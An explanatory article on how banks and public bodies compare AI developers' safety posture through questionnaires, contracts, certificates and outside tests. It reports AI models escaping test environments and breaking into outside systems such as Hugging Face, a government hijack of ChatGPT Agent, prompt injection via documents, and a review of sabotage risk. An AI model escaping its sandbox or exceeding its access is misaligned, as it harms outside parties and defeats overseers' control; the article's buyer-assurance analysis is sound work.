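# How Enterprise Buyers Rank AI Developers by Safety Posture

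## What safety means to a company buying AI

Companies and public bodies buy general-purpose AI models from a small group of suppliers. These include frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Buyers compare them on performance, price and safety. Safety can refer to risks ranging from a leaked customer record to human extinction.

A hypothetical bank wants an AI assistant for its staff that will read customer files, draft replies and make changes in the bank's own systems. Three frontier developers have each offered a model. Such purchases are ordinary. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) relays Anthropic's account that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use its model Claude, and that Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through it. All three models do well in the bank's trial,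 which is also common. In TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback*, Bret Greenstein of the consultancy West Monroe said the platforms are roughly equivalent for most users, so the choice comes down to cost, the difficulty of switching, and risk. Someone on the purchasing team then asks which developer is the safest.

### The parts of a safety posture

A developer's safety posture is what outsiders can see it say and do about the harms its AI could cause. A buyer such as a bank is one of those outsiders, since it cannot watch a model being trained or sit in on the decision to release it.

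Part of a developer's safety posture is product safety, meaning whether a model is secure, reliable and private in the customer's own use. A bank wants to know whether the assistant will invent an account balance, whether a hostile email can trick it into sending out a file, and what happens to the bank's data. Banks fear that knowledge they share with developers could help train future competitors, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026). Such worries dominate when researchers ask buyers what holds them back. *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, from the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports a survey of 820 decision makers in which 55% named reliability and invented answers as their top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53% cited privacy and security. Futurum asked about obstacles to adoption, so the figures don't measure how much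 the same people worry about catastrophe.

Frontier safety means that a developer prevents large-scale harm from its most capable models, whoever uses them. If a criminal group uses a model to bring down a power grid, frontier safety has failed, even if the bank's assistant works perfectly. The most extreme danger is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

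A developer can be good at one of these and poor at the other, and a measure that helps one sometimes hurts the other. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer data from its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days to spot new kinds of cyberattack. This was a frontier-safety measure, but for a bank it also meant a month of customer files on a supplier's servers. Anthropic conceded in a report that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. After complaints, the company built a replacement with more than 100 customers, including investment banks, and released an early version in November. Customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but in their own cloud storage and under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software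 periodically scans the data there for signs of an attack and alerts both sides, but Anthropic cannot open the data behind an alert.

OpenAI is the opposite case. Metz reported that it offers eligible customers zero data retention on its most advanced models and is testing a way to hide prompts from itself even during processing. This is nearly all the data control the bank could want. Yet in July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to cut them off from the internet and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. No bank suffered from such an incident, according to *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (Business Standard, 2026, carrying reporting by Reuters), and OpenAI said that the models had run with fewer safeguards than its public products have. A customer with a zero-retention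 contract would have lost nothing. The contrast between the two companies is not absolute, though. OpenAI publishes a policy on catastrophic risk, and Anthropic admitted that its own agents had broken out of their test environments three times to attack other companies' systems, according to *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, also defines privacy, security, safety and accountability as separate properties of an AI system. It cites studies in which training that improved one property consistently made others worse, and it reports no known framework for handling the trade-offs. A purchasing team that asks for "the safest" model has therefore not specified which of these properties matter most to it.

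### Commitments and conduct

For both product safety and frontier safety, the bank has to distinguish what a developer commits to from what it does. Developers set out their main commitments on catastrophic harm in a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A developer usually names a capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, sets a threshold at which that capability becomes dangerous, and tests new models against it. The developer promises stronger safeguards, tighter security or a delay if a model crosses the threshold. These frameworks began as voluntary documents, and developers can rewrite them. Anthropic's 2023 framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, barred the company from training more capable models without proven safety measures. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic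 replaced that prohibition with published roadmaps and risk reports. TechTarget quoted its reasoning that if careful developers had held back, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, limits and safeguards. It covers one model at one date, unlike the framework, which covers a company's policy over years. The bank's security team can check the card for results on hidden instructions planted in documents, an important risk for an assistant that reads customers' files. The card may also include frontier safety tests, such as whether the model helps with cyberattacks or weapons. Developers also report how hard outsiders tried to break the safeguards. For instance, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that government bodies, private firms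 and its own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses. The developer writes the card itself, so the bank has to decide how far to believe it. The card may also leave out important results, since Stanford HAI found that nearly all leading developers report results on capability tests but few do so for tests of responsible behaviour.

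A developer's conduct can be stricter or looser than its written commitments suggest. Three days after Anthropic loosened its framework, the US government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A buyer who read only the revised framework that week might have concluded that Anthropic had given in to pressure.

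### Why a buyer might care about harm to others

Most of the damage from a frontier-safety failure would fall on people who didn't buy the AI. The bank still has its own reasons to care about frontier safety, some much stronger than others.

The most concrete risk for a buyer is losing access to a model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, because officials had learned of a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned nearly three weeks later, on July 1, with an added filter that blocks the reported technique and passes such requests to an older model, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts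 export controls* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* noted that firms with only US staff also lost service, and advised companies to search their internal tools for anything that still called the missing models.

Moving to another model takes time. In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people working on AI projects, and 47% said their companies had replaced the model in a working system during the past year. Of those companies, 70% needed at least several weeks of extra engineering and 36% needed more than a month, according to Playtech's *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un*, a Romanian account of the results. In 45% of cases, the new model performed worse, or the company had to rebuild part of the application or went back to the old model.

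Picking the developer with the best frontier safety may not keep the bank's service running. Anthropic claimed that Fable's safeguards were the most effective on any model yet released, and that rival models could find the same software flaws without any trick, but the government still recalled Fable. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that account, but if it is even roughly right, the risk of withdrawal depends on both how dangerous a model is and whether officials happen to be looking at it.

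Agents that exceed their permissions are a more immediate worry. An agent is a program that chooses its own steps and carries them out using other software, as the bank's assistant would. After the Hugging Face attack, several US banks set up teams to study how the models had escaped and whether their own systems had similar weaknesses. Business Standard, citing unnamed sources, reported that banks limited agents' running time and credentials, moved passwords and activity logs out of their reach, and reviewed "kill switches". They also rehearsed processing loans and checking for fraud with the agent turned off. One source described a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest models. Frontier safety and product safety overlap here, because a developer's failure to contain a model in its own laboratory is some evidence of what the model might do with a bank employee's login. The evidence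 is imperfect because the tests used reduced safeguards.

It remains unclear whether the companies that develop AI systems or the customers that buy them should be liable for harm, according to Stanford HAI's report. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said that they would not let outside AI agents log in to customer accounts, while Wells Fargo changed its terms so that customers use such agents at their own risk, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. JPMorgan's new terms, in force from January 2027, treat whatever an agent does as authorised by the customer who gave it access. When a bank buys an AI assistant, the developer's lawyers may propose a similar clause that makes the bank responsible for what the assistant does.

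Bad publicity also tends to fall on the company that deployed the AI. In a survey of 3,221 executives, four in five said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year, according to Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*. IBM, which sells AI and advice about it, commissioned the survey. The survey's definition of an incident ranged from security breaches to decision errors, most of which would count as product safety.

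Employees may also dislike working with a supplier they consider reckless, and directors may not want to fund one on ethical grounds. Jerry Shu, co-founder of the software company Daylit, told TechTarget that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon let companies choose models "aligned with their own values". There is little evidence that many do so. The staff preferences Greenstein discussed in the same article were for Claude's tools, and that attachment would make it hard for a company to leave Anthropic for any reason, including safety.

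### The externality objection

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and they expect buyers and sellers to neglect it. Suppose the most careful of the three developers costs the bank $500,000 a year more than the others. Suppose too that choosing it puts enough pressure on the market to cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a million. That reduction is worth an average of $10 million a year to the world, but only $1,000 to the bank if it would bear one ten-thousandth of the damage. The bank's shareholders would therefore lose money on a choice that benefits the world by 20 times its extra cost.

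Developers face a similar problem. Anthropic told investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, leaving risks that its own approach cannot fully reduce, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as saying that the company will not slow development on its own. Kashyap Kompella, founder of the research firm RPA2AI, argued in TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026) that competition makes it futile to ask developers to restrain themselves. A bank that pays more for a careful supplier could still lose its model because of an incident at another developer. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation across the industry, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks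 spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

The objection does not apply to all of the bank's reasons. Losing a model or having an agent run out of control in the payments system would harm the bank itself, so it will pay something to avoid either. Liability and reputation are weaker reasons, since few people would trace a stranger's attack on a power grid back to a bank that used the same developer. The dispute over data retention fits the objection closely, because customers resisted a measure that reduced their privacy and mostly protected others. But the replacement kept the scanning and removed most of the privacy loss, and more than 100 customers helped design it. Buyers may accept frontier safety measures quite readily when they have to give up little in return.

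### Who decides, and how the model reaches them

Several people in the bank have a say, and they look at different parts of a developer's safety posture. The board is accountable for the overall level of risk. The chief information officer (CIO) runs the systems and has to work with the supplier after the purchase. The security team studies how an attacker could turn the assistant against the bank, lawyers negotiate who pays if something goes wrong, and procurement runs the selection process, usually with questionnaires and scores. None of these jobs includes assessing the risk of catastrophic harm to strangers, so it comes up only if someone chooses to raise it.

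Many companies have yet to decide who is in charge of AI. The research firm Gartner, which sells advice to CIOs, found that 71% of CIOs planned to deploy agents within 12 months and 21% had AI governance in place, according to ITPro's *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI*. Its analysts recommended that one central authority decide on spending, risk and security together. Gartner analyst Lauren Kornutick told TechTarget that companies should build an independent assessment into their purchasing rather than wait for regulation. She also suggested asking whether a task needs a frontier model.

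How much any of these people can decide depends on how the bank buys the model. It can sign directly with the developer and negotiate over data and liability, or it can rent the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, often under a contract it already has. Safeguards do not always carry over from one route to the other. Anthropic said that its new data controls would work on both, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, but it told investors that its customer identity checks vary by route. Cloud providers also sell their own models, so they may prefer that the bank buy one of those.

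A bank may also get a model inside software it buys from someone else. Many banks rent their core systems from a few specialist suppliers. *Jack Henry is using Google AI to defend 7,400 institutions* (Pape, 2026) reported that Fiserv chose OpenAI, FIS chose Anthropic and Jack Henry chose Google. It added that the supervisory guidance that would otherwise apply leaves out AI agents. Cognizant, a consultancy that sells help with running several models, wrote in *AI Foundation platforms and models in banking* that banks ended up with several at once without choosing to, because business units picked their own tools and software vendors built in others. Our bank may spend months comparing three developers and then find that a supplier has already installed a model from one of them.

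## How purchasing teams and boards compare vendors

Before signing anything, the bank puts each developer through a vendor risk assessment, a formal review of the harm a supplier could cause it. Staff sort the planned use by risk, send the vendor a questionnaire, check the answers with security specialists and lawyers, and negotiate a contract. The vendor then goes on a list of approved suppliers until the contract comes up for renewal. Staff could consider frontier safety at any of these steps, but the standard forms hardly cover it, so someone at the bank has to bring it up.

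### Sorting the use by risk

The *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) comes from FS-ISAC, an industry body through which financial firms share information about cyber threats. Staff at Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Mastercard and other firms contributed to it. A risk manager using the guide rates the planned use from 1 to 3 in five areas, such as how much confidential data it involves and how well the business would cope if the service failed. The highest rating determines how many questions the vendor has to answer. The bank's assistant reads customer files, so it would probably get a 3, and its vendor would have to answer the longest set of questions.

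State agencies must complete the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) for every purchase or renewal of generative AI, and for free tools if staff enter state data. The most serious category sets the overall risk level, so a tool that handles confidential data counts as high risk even if a security breach would do limited damage.

Both methods rate the use rather than the developer. If the bank wanted the same model only for internal research, it would send the vendor a short list of basic questions, although the model would be just as dangerous in a criminal's hands. A risk manager could raise frontier safety under resilience by noting that the government might order a model off the market, as it did with Fable 5. Lauren Kornutick of Gartner told TechTarget that companies should build safety into their risk tiers, but she meant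 extra controls on a company's own use of AI.

### What the questionnaires ask

Several organisations publish standard questionnaires, which save vendors from answering different questions for every customer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) covers governance, security, privacy and resilience. The alliance, a nonprofit that writes security standards for cloud computing, links the questions to its *AI Controls Matrix*, a long list of safeguards that a vendor should have.

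Shared Assessments, a membership body for vendor-risk managers, licenses the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) and added a section on AI to it in 2024. Its *Coming Soon* says the AI content in the 2026 edition follows ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and helps buyers judge a vendor's fairness, transparency and accountability. *SIG 2026*, from Mitratech, which sells software that includes the SIG, says the edition adds no new areas of risk. Rescana, which also sells to vendor-risk teams, puts the full version of the questionnaire at several hundred questions.

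Public bodies have their own forms. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* is for state agencies buying AI from outside vendors. The *FactSheet for AI Systems* comes from the GovAI Coalition, which had over 850 US public agencies as members by August 2025.

| Form | Contents | Items on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth of Virginia | 8 risk ratings, 7 prohibitions, 17 contract terms | 0 |
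| GovAI Coalition | 24 fields, two of them for names | 0 |
| California Department of Technology, part 1 | 15 lettered questions | 0 |
| FS-ISAC | 7 categories of vendor questions | No category for it |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 243 control objectives in 18 security domains | Incomplete; an annex is due in December 2027 |
| Shared Assessments | Several hundred questions in about 20 domains | No public count, because the questions are under licence |

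California's form uses the word "catastrophic" to describe the worst effects of a security breach on the state's own systems and information. The GovAI Coalition asks four questions about bias and one about the vendor's "responsible AI strategy", for which it requests links. A frontier developer could answer the latter with its safety framework. Virginia asks whether the vendor protects its model from theft and filters harmful output. Both matter for frontier safety, since a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards, but Virginia lists them as ordinary security controls.

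Buyers' own forms cover similar topics. The *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025), which the American civil liberties group ACLU sends to its suppliers, covers security, privacy, copyright, bias, fairness, transparency and environmental impact. Torossian's *What Procurement Asks AI Vendors Now* (2026) lists seven concerns that buyers raise, including invented answers, the difficulty of switching, and how the vendor handled past incidents, but catastrophic risk is not among them. The omission is more telling because Torossian advises companies on public relations and so has a reason to make buyers sound demanding.

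One reason for the gap is that most vendors don't train frontier models. A purchasing team has no reason to ask a ten-person company that sells a permit-processing tool when it would halt development of a model that could help build biological weapons. The tool may still run on a frontier developer's model, and Virginia requires an inventory of such models, with the provider and version of each. FS-ISAC's form has a similar category for a vendor's own suppliers. A purchasing team could use the inventory to look up each developer's safety record, though neither form includes that step.

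The Cloud Security Alliance is trying to fill the gap. In April 2026 the CSAI Foundation, a nonprofit the alliance created for AI security, announced an annex on catastrophic risk. It will cover loss of human oversight and uncontrolled behaviour, which the existing matrix does not fully address, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026). The alliance wrote in *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* that these "are not traditional enterprise incidents", because the consequences could be irreversible and affect all of society. Its experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security are still writing the controls, which the foundation wants to focus on what people can test in production. Such controls should help the bank find out whether staff can stop a runaway assistant, but they may reveal much less about whether the developer can contain a model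 during training.

### Checking the answers and writing the contract

A completed questionnaire may contain very little information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson et al., 2026) draws on 39 completed GovAI FactSheets and interviews with 19 people who sold AI to public agencies or worked in them. Vendors described their products' purposes quite well, but 22 of the 39 FactSheets gave almost no information about training data, and 21 reported no performance results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no number. One vendor that did give a number claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" but did not describe the test.

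The researchers traced much of this to how vendors use the form. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them as advertising, and one said it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". The coalition mainly checks that the answers are complete. Many vendors left the field about their responsible AI strategy blank, gave a broken link or said the work was still in progress. Agencies often rely on security certificates instead. The vendors interviewed were small companies. Frontier developers have far more staff to write such documents and may well do better, but they have the same incentive to advertise.

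Kuehnert and colleagues still found the forms useful for starting a conversation. An agency can ask what a vague answer means, and some vendors were more open once they trusted the agency not to use an imperfect answer against them. The bank's security team is best placed to have this conversation about frontier safety. The common question about past incidents could lead to one about models escaping from the developer's tests. The team has its own reason to ask, since the assistant will have access to the bank's systems if the plan goes ahead.

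In Virginia, the official who will own the system leads the review with the officers for data governance, information security and procurement. A lawyer joins if the system affects the public. The reviewers check whether the vendor has tested for attacks such as hidden instructions. High-risk systems also need red-teaming, in which people try to make the AI misbehave. The reviewers record who did the red-teaming and whether the vendor fixed any critical problems.

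The lawyers then try to turn the vendor's answers into obligations. Virginia's 17 contract terms include limits on training with state data, the right to return to an earlier version of a model, and notice of AI failures. These terms concern the system the state is buying. A bank's lawyer could also ask for notice if the developer weakens its safety framework or loses control of a model in testing, but the form doesn't include either request.

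Terms can also change after signing. Korolov (2024), in *Weighing risk and reward with gen AI vendor selection*, described how Zoom gave itself the right in March 2023 to train models on customers' data, then reversed the change after customers discovered it that summer and protested. Insight, a technology firm that Korolov interviewed, has a team check the original contract and every later amendment, and sends risky terms to executives. The same team could watch for changes to a developer's safety framework, but the framework usually sits outside the contract, so the developer can change it without the customer's consent.

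### Gates, scores and reputation

The bank can combine its findings in two formal ways. The first is a gate, a requirement that a vendor must meet to be considered at all. Virginia's seven prohibitions are gates. One bars agencies from using a system for decisions if nobody can explain how it works. Most of the seven restrict what the state does with AI, but two require the vendor to deal with copyright and, for systems that affect the public, to disclose its training data. A developer that refused would fail even if its model were excellent and its price low.

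A weighted score is the sum of a vendor's marks on several criteria, each multiplied by its importance, so a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Aona AI, which sells tools for managing AI risk, offers a simple version with a total out of 50. A total of 45 or more means low risk, and anything below 25 means the purchase should stop until the vendor has a formal plan to fix the problems. If frontier safety were worth five of the 50 points, a developer could score zero on it and still count as low risk. Aona AI warns that a vendor with a total of 40 may still have a critical gap, so buyers should look at each part separately.

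Frontier safety would therefore have far more influence as a pass-or-fail gate than as one item among many in a score. But the bank would have to define clearly what counts as failing. If it excluded every developer whose models had broken out of a test environment, it would rule out both OpenAI and Anthropic. FS-ISAC's questionnaire produces no risk rating, so each firm has to rate the vendor by its own methods.

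Purchasing teams may do most of their sorting before any developer fills in a questionnaire, because they only send questionnaires to developers they know and take seriously. Yexi Liu, CIO of the food company Rich Products, told Korolov that his company had worked with Gartner, McKinsey and others to learn about the market and what other companies were doing. Rich Products had already picked Microsoft, SAP and Salesforce as its broadest AI suppliers. Greenstein, the West Monroe consultant, told TechTarget that executives were rushing to buy the best tools for fear of missing out, but also worried about choices that "could blow up on them later".

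A developer's reputation for frontier safety can count in this informal ranking even though the form has no question about it. A CIO who has read about an escaped model may leave its developer off the shortlist, and one who admires a developer's stance may consider that developer first. These choices leave little record, so the effect of reputation is hard to measure. The impressions can also be wrong. A developer that publishes its failures gives the press more to write about than one that hides them, so a buyer who relies on headlines may penalize the more open developer.

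Once the bank approves a developer, it has less reason to reassess it. FS-ISAC recommends updating the assessment periodically, and California requires a new one at renewal or when an agency turns on AI features that the original did not cover. Neither triggers a review when a developer changes its safety framework. The person responsible for the system would have to notice the change and persuade colleagues to review the developer again. Renewal is a good time to do this because the bank can still decline to renew.

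### What reaches the board

Board papers are usually confidential, so outsiders know little about what directors hear when a company chooses an AI developer. The forms suggest that the comparison normally stays with management. Virginia requires signatures from the system's owner, its data and security officers and sometimes a lawyer. California has the CIO complete the first part of its form. FS-ISAC combines the risk analysis and the vendor's answers in a final report, which it keeps as a record of the decision. If a bank's directors received that report, they would read about data, security and compliance, but not about frontier safety unless someone had added it.

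Directors are more likely to hear about AI after something goes wrong. The IBM survey suggests that such incidents often reach boards or senior leaders, but it doesn't show that directors compare developers, let alone on catastrophic risk.

Advice to boards has concentrated on dependence on suppliers. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, told boards, finance chiefs and procurement leaders not to renew a contract without written exit terms, a limit on price rises and an agreed measure of success. She also advised listing critical suppliers' leadership and continuity plans on the risk register, where a company tracks its risks. Her example was the dominant AI chipmaker, which temporarily lost its chief executive without a formal succession plan. The credit rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook on the company. Sweeney is a consultant to small and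 mid-sized companies and was writing an opinion piece, which isn't evidence of what boards do. Her advice would at least give a director grounds to ask who controls a developer and what might make it withdraw a model.

### Why buyers use several developers

Buyers began to worry about suppliers' leadership in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within three days, nearly all its employees had threatened to leave. Korolov cited an O'Reilly survey in which 23% of companies used an OpenAI model and 1% used Google's Bard, the nearest commercial competitor. Many products depended entirely on OpenAI, and their owners had to consider what they would do if it stopped working. Altman returned within days, but by January 2024 Korolov had listed independence from any one model among the main questions for buyers, alongside training data, copyright and added value.

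The crisis also showed that a safeguard can alarm customers. A board's power to remove the chief executive is one of the few internal checks on a frontier developer, and people worried about catastrophic risk may want boards to have it. But its use looked like a business threat to companies running their customer service on ChatGPT.

Buyers have since had more reasons to worry about continuity, including the recall of Fable and the federal government's break with Anthropic. After that break, Gartner analyst Lydia Clougherty Jones told TechTarget that any model could come under outside control and any contract could be terminated suddenly. Dion Hinchliffe of Futurum advised companies to treat model risk "as a portfolio issue", by which he meant keeping their own rules, audits and monitoring separate from any one developer so that they could use several and drop one if necessary.

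This becomes easier if Greenstein is right that the leading models are roughly equivalent, so that buyers can choose on cost, ease of change and risk. He has moved clients between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and says the models constantly overtake one another. If the bank picks today's best model, it may have the second-best in a few months. The bank could also choose between developers on frontier safety, since it would give up little by picking the more careful one, but it can avoid that decision by approving all three.

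Using several developers weakens the effect of any ranking. A developer only has to be good enough to get onto the approved list, and after that a bank may send it work because it is cheaper or better at a particular task. A bank with three developers also gives money to the least careful of them. But it can punish a developer more easily, because after a serious incident it can move work to another model it already runs. A bank with one supplier may have to put up with the incident. Greenstein warned that switching works better for models that sit behind a company's own software than for tools that staff use directly.

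Using several developers protects the bank only from problems that the developers don't share. Suppose that each year, each developer has a 10% chance of having to withdraw its model because of a problem of its own, and there is a 3% chance of an event that takes every frontier model offline. With one supplier, the bank has about a 13% chance of losing its assistant in a given year. With two interchangeable suppliers whose own problems are unrelated, the chance falls to about 4%, even assuming that two failures in the same year always overlap. Three quarters of that remaining risk comes from the shared event. The industry-wide crackdown that Anthropic warned investors about would be such an event. A bank with several suppliers therefore still has a reason to care about every developer's frontier safety, although it has little power to improve it.

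Suppliers can also depend on the same companies. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reported that 48% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came through its cloud partners, Amazon and Google. If the bank rents Claude and a rival model through the same cloud provider, one failure or contract dispute there could cut off its access to both.

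The tools for supervising AI can create another dependency. In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced ventures to help companies deploy AI, and both were also selling software to check and coordinate agents. A blog post for the consultancy Thoughtworks argued that no vendor can credibly supply rules that recommend against using its own products. Thoughtworks has an interest in this argument, since consultancies compete with the developers for deployment work. But the bank would find it harder to drop a developer, or to notice that it should, if that developer also supplied the software that monitors the bank's agents.

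## The documents, tests and audits that buyers rely on

The developers return the bank's questionnaires with supporting documents, which may include a safety framework, a system card, a security certificate and a report from an outside tester. Ideally the bank would have third-party assurance, meaning that an outside body has checked and confirmed that a developer's claims or practices meet a stated standard. This is common for data security but has barely begun for frontier safety, so the bank has to combine evidence from sources that vary in how much they depend on the developer.

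### What developers write about themselves

Developers pay for their own frameworks and system cards. Some also publish risk reports, in which they assess how likely their models are to cause a particular kind of harm and whether their safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates research, and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

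These documents record what a developer claimed and when, which can matter in a lawsuit. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general called the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a court to make it give up any profits from risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The state relies on general rules against unfair business practices and public nuisances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the state wins, developers could face legal consequences for their safety claims even when no AI law requires them to make those claims.

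Buyers cannot tell from a developer's documents what the developer left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how outsiders assessed frontier developers up to December 2025 and found that system cards often omitted the methods behind a test. Some did not name the outside testers, so a buyer could not contact them. Anthropic also removed five passages from the public version of its February 2026 risk report. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read a version that included them, but a buyer with only the public version cannot judge how much they matter.

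### What a certificate covers

The SOC 2 report is the most familiar of the security certificates that public agencies fall back on. To produce one, an accounting firm examines a company's controls over its customers' data, such as who can log in. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks and keep improving how it handles them. A certification body checks that the company does so, and, as with SOC 2, the company pays for the examination.

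A SOC 2 report is useful evidence of product safety because the bank will be sending customer files to the developer. Neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO 42001 certificate shows that a model is safe. An ISO 42001 auditor can confirm that a developer has a procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, but the developer could follow the procedure, make the wrong decision and keep its certificate. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) classes the standard as guidance for companies' internal use and distinguishes checks on a company's processes from checks on the AI itself.

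Certificates are also weaker evidence of frontier security than a buyer might assume. Conventional security audits are mature and some leading developers use them, but Brundage and colleagues found much less outside scrutiny of how developers protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A developer could have an excellent login system for customers and a poorly guarded training cluster. A buyer who judged one by the other would be making what the paper calls an abstraction error, in which the auditor is right about the part examined but readers draw the wrong conclusion about the company. The paper notes that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

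### Tests by evaluators and governments

Outside testers, some of whom work for governments, examine the model itself. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the UK has its own AI Security Institute. Taxpayers fund both, and developers take part voluntarily.

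Private evaluators generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, says OpenAI pays its assessors with money or subsidised computing time, and that the payment does not depend on the results. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier safety.

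A good test can show that a danger exists. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and could then take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. The attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI presents this as a success of its cooperation with governments, but such flaws should worry a bank planning to give an assistant access to its systems.

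Testers find it much harder to show that a danger is absent than that it is present. They may have only a few weeks, and a model may have abilities that appear only with more sophisticated methods than the testers used. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations prompted models as a user would prompt a chatbot. A model that gives safe answers in a chat might still do something harmful when it has tools and several hours to work.

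### Tracing one claim

Suppose OpenAI's sales team tells the bank that outsiders tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models, for dangerous capabilities before release. The bank's security team would first check the system card for the names of the testers, the version they tested and the results. The team could conclude little from a missing result, because OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

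The bank's next step is to look for the testers' own accounts. METR (2026) published a summary of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, so the bank can check each part of the claim against it.

| Part of the claim | What METR's summary supports | What the bank takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders tested the model | METR did so under a nondisclosure agreement | The work of any testers who published nothing |
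| They did so before release | METR describes a predeployment evaluation | Whether a bad result would have delayed the release |
| They tested the model on sale | OpenAI supplied the final version and a "railfree" one | Whether the product has changed since |
| They looked for dangerous capabilities | METR ran a set of software tasks | Tests for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons |
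| They reported freely | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post | How far the approval shaped the text |

METR also received the model's raw chain of thought (the working notes it writes before answering) and OpenAI's answers to a risk questionnaire. This is far more than the bank could get on its own. But METR warned that its measurement depended heavily on its own judgement about how to handle the results. The bank can conclude that METR tested a final version on software tasks before release and published an account that OpenAI had approved. To support the broader claim, the bank would have to ask OpenAI who tested for the other dangers and whether those testers can speak to customers.

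### From tests to audits

An auditor would also examine the company behind the model. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a step in this direction. For a pilot review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, a draft of its staff's critique, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) later reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of its users or developer, and assessed how much Anthropic had redacted and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. The bank still cannot read the redacted passages, but it can learn whether an outside reviewer considers the redactions reasonable.

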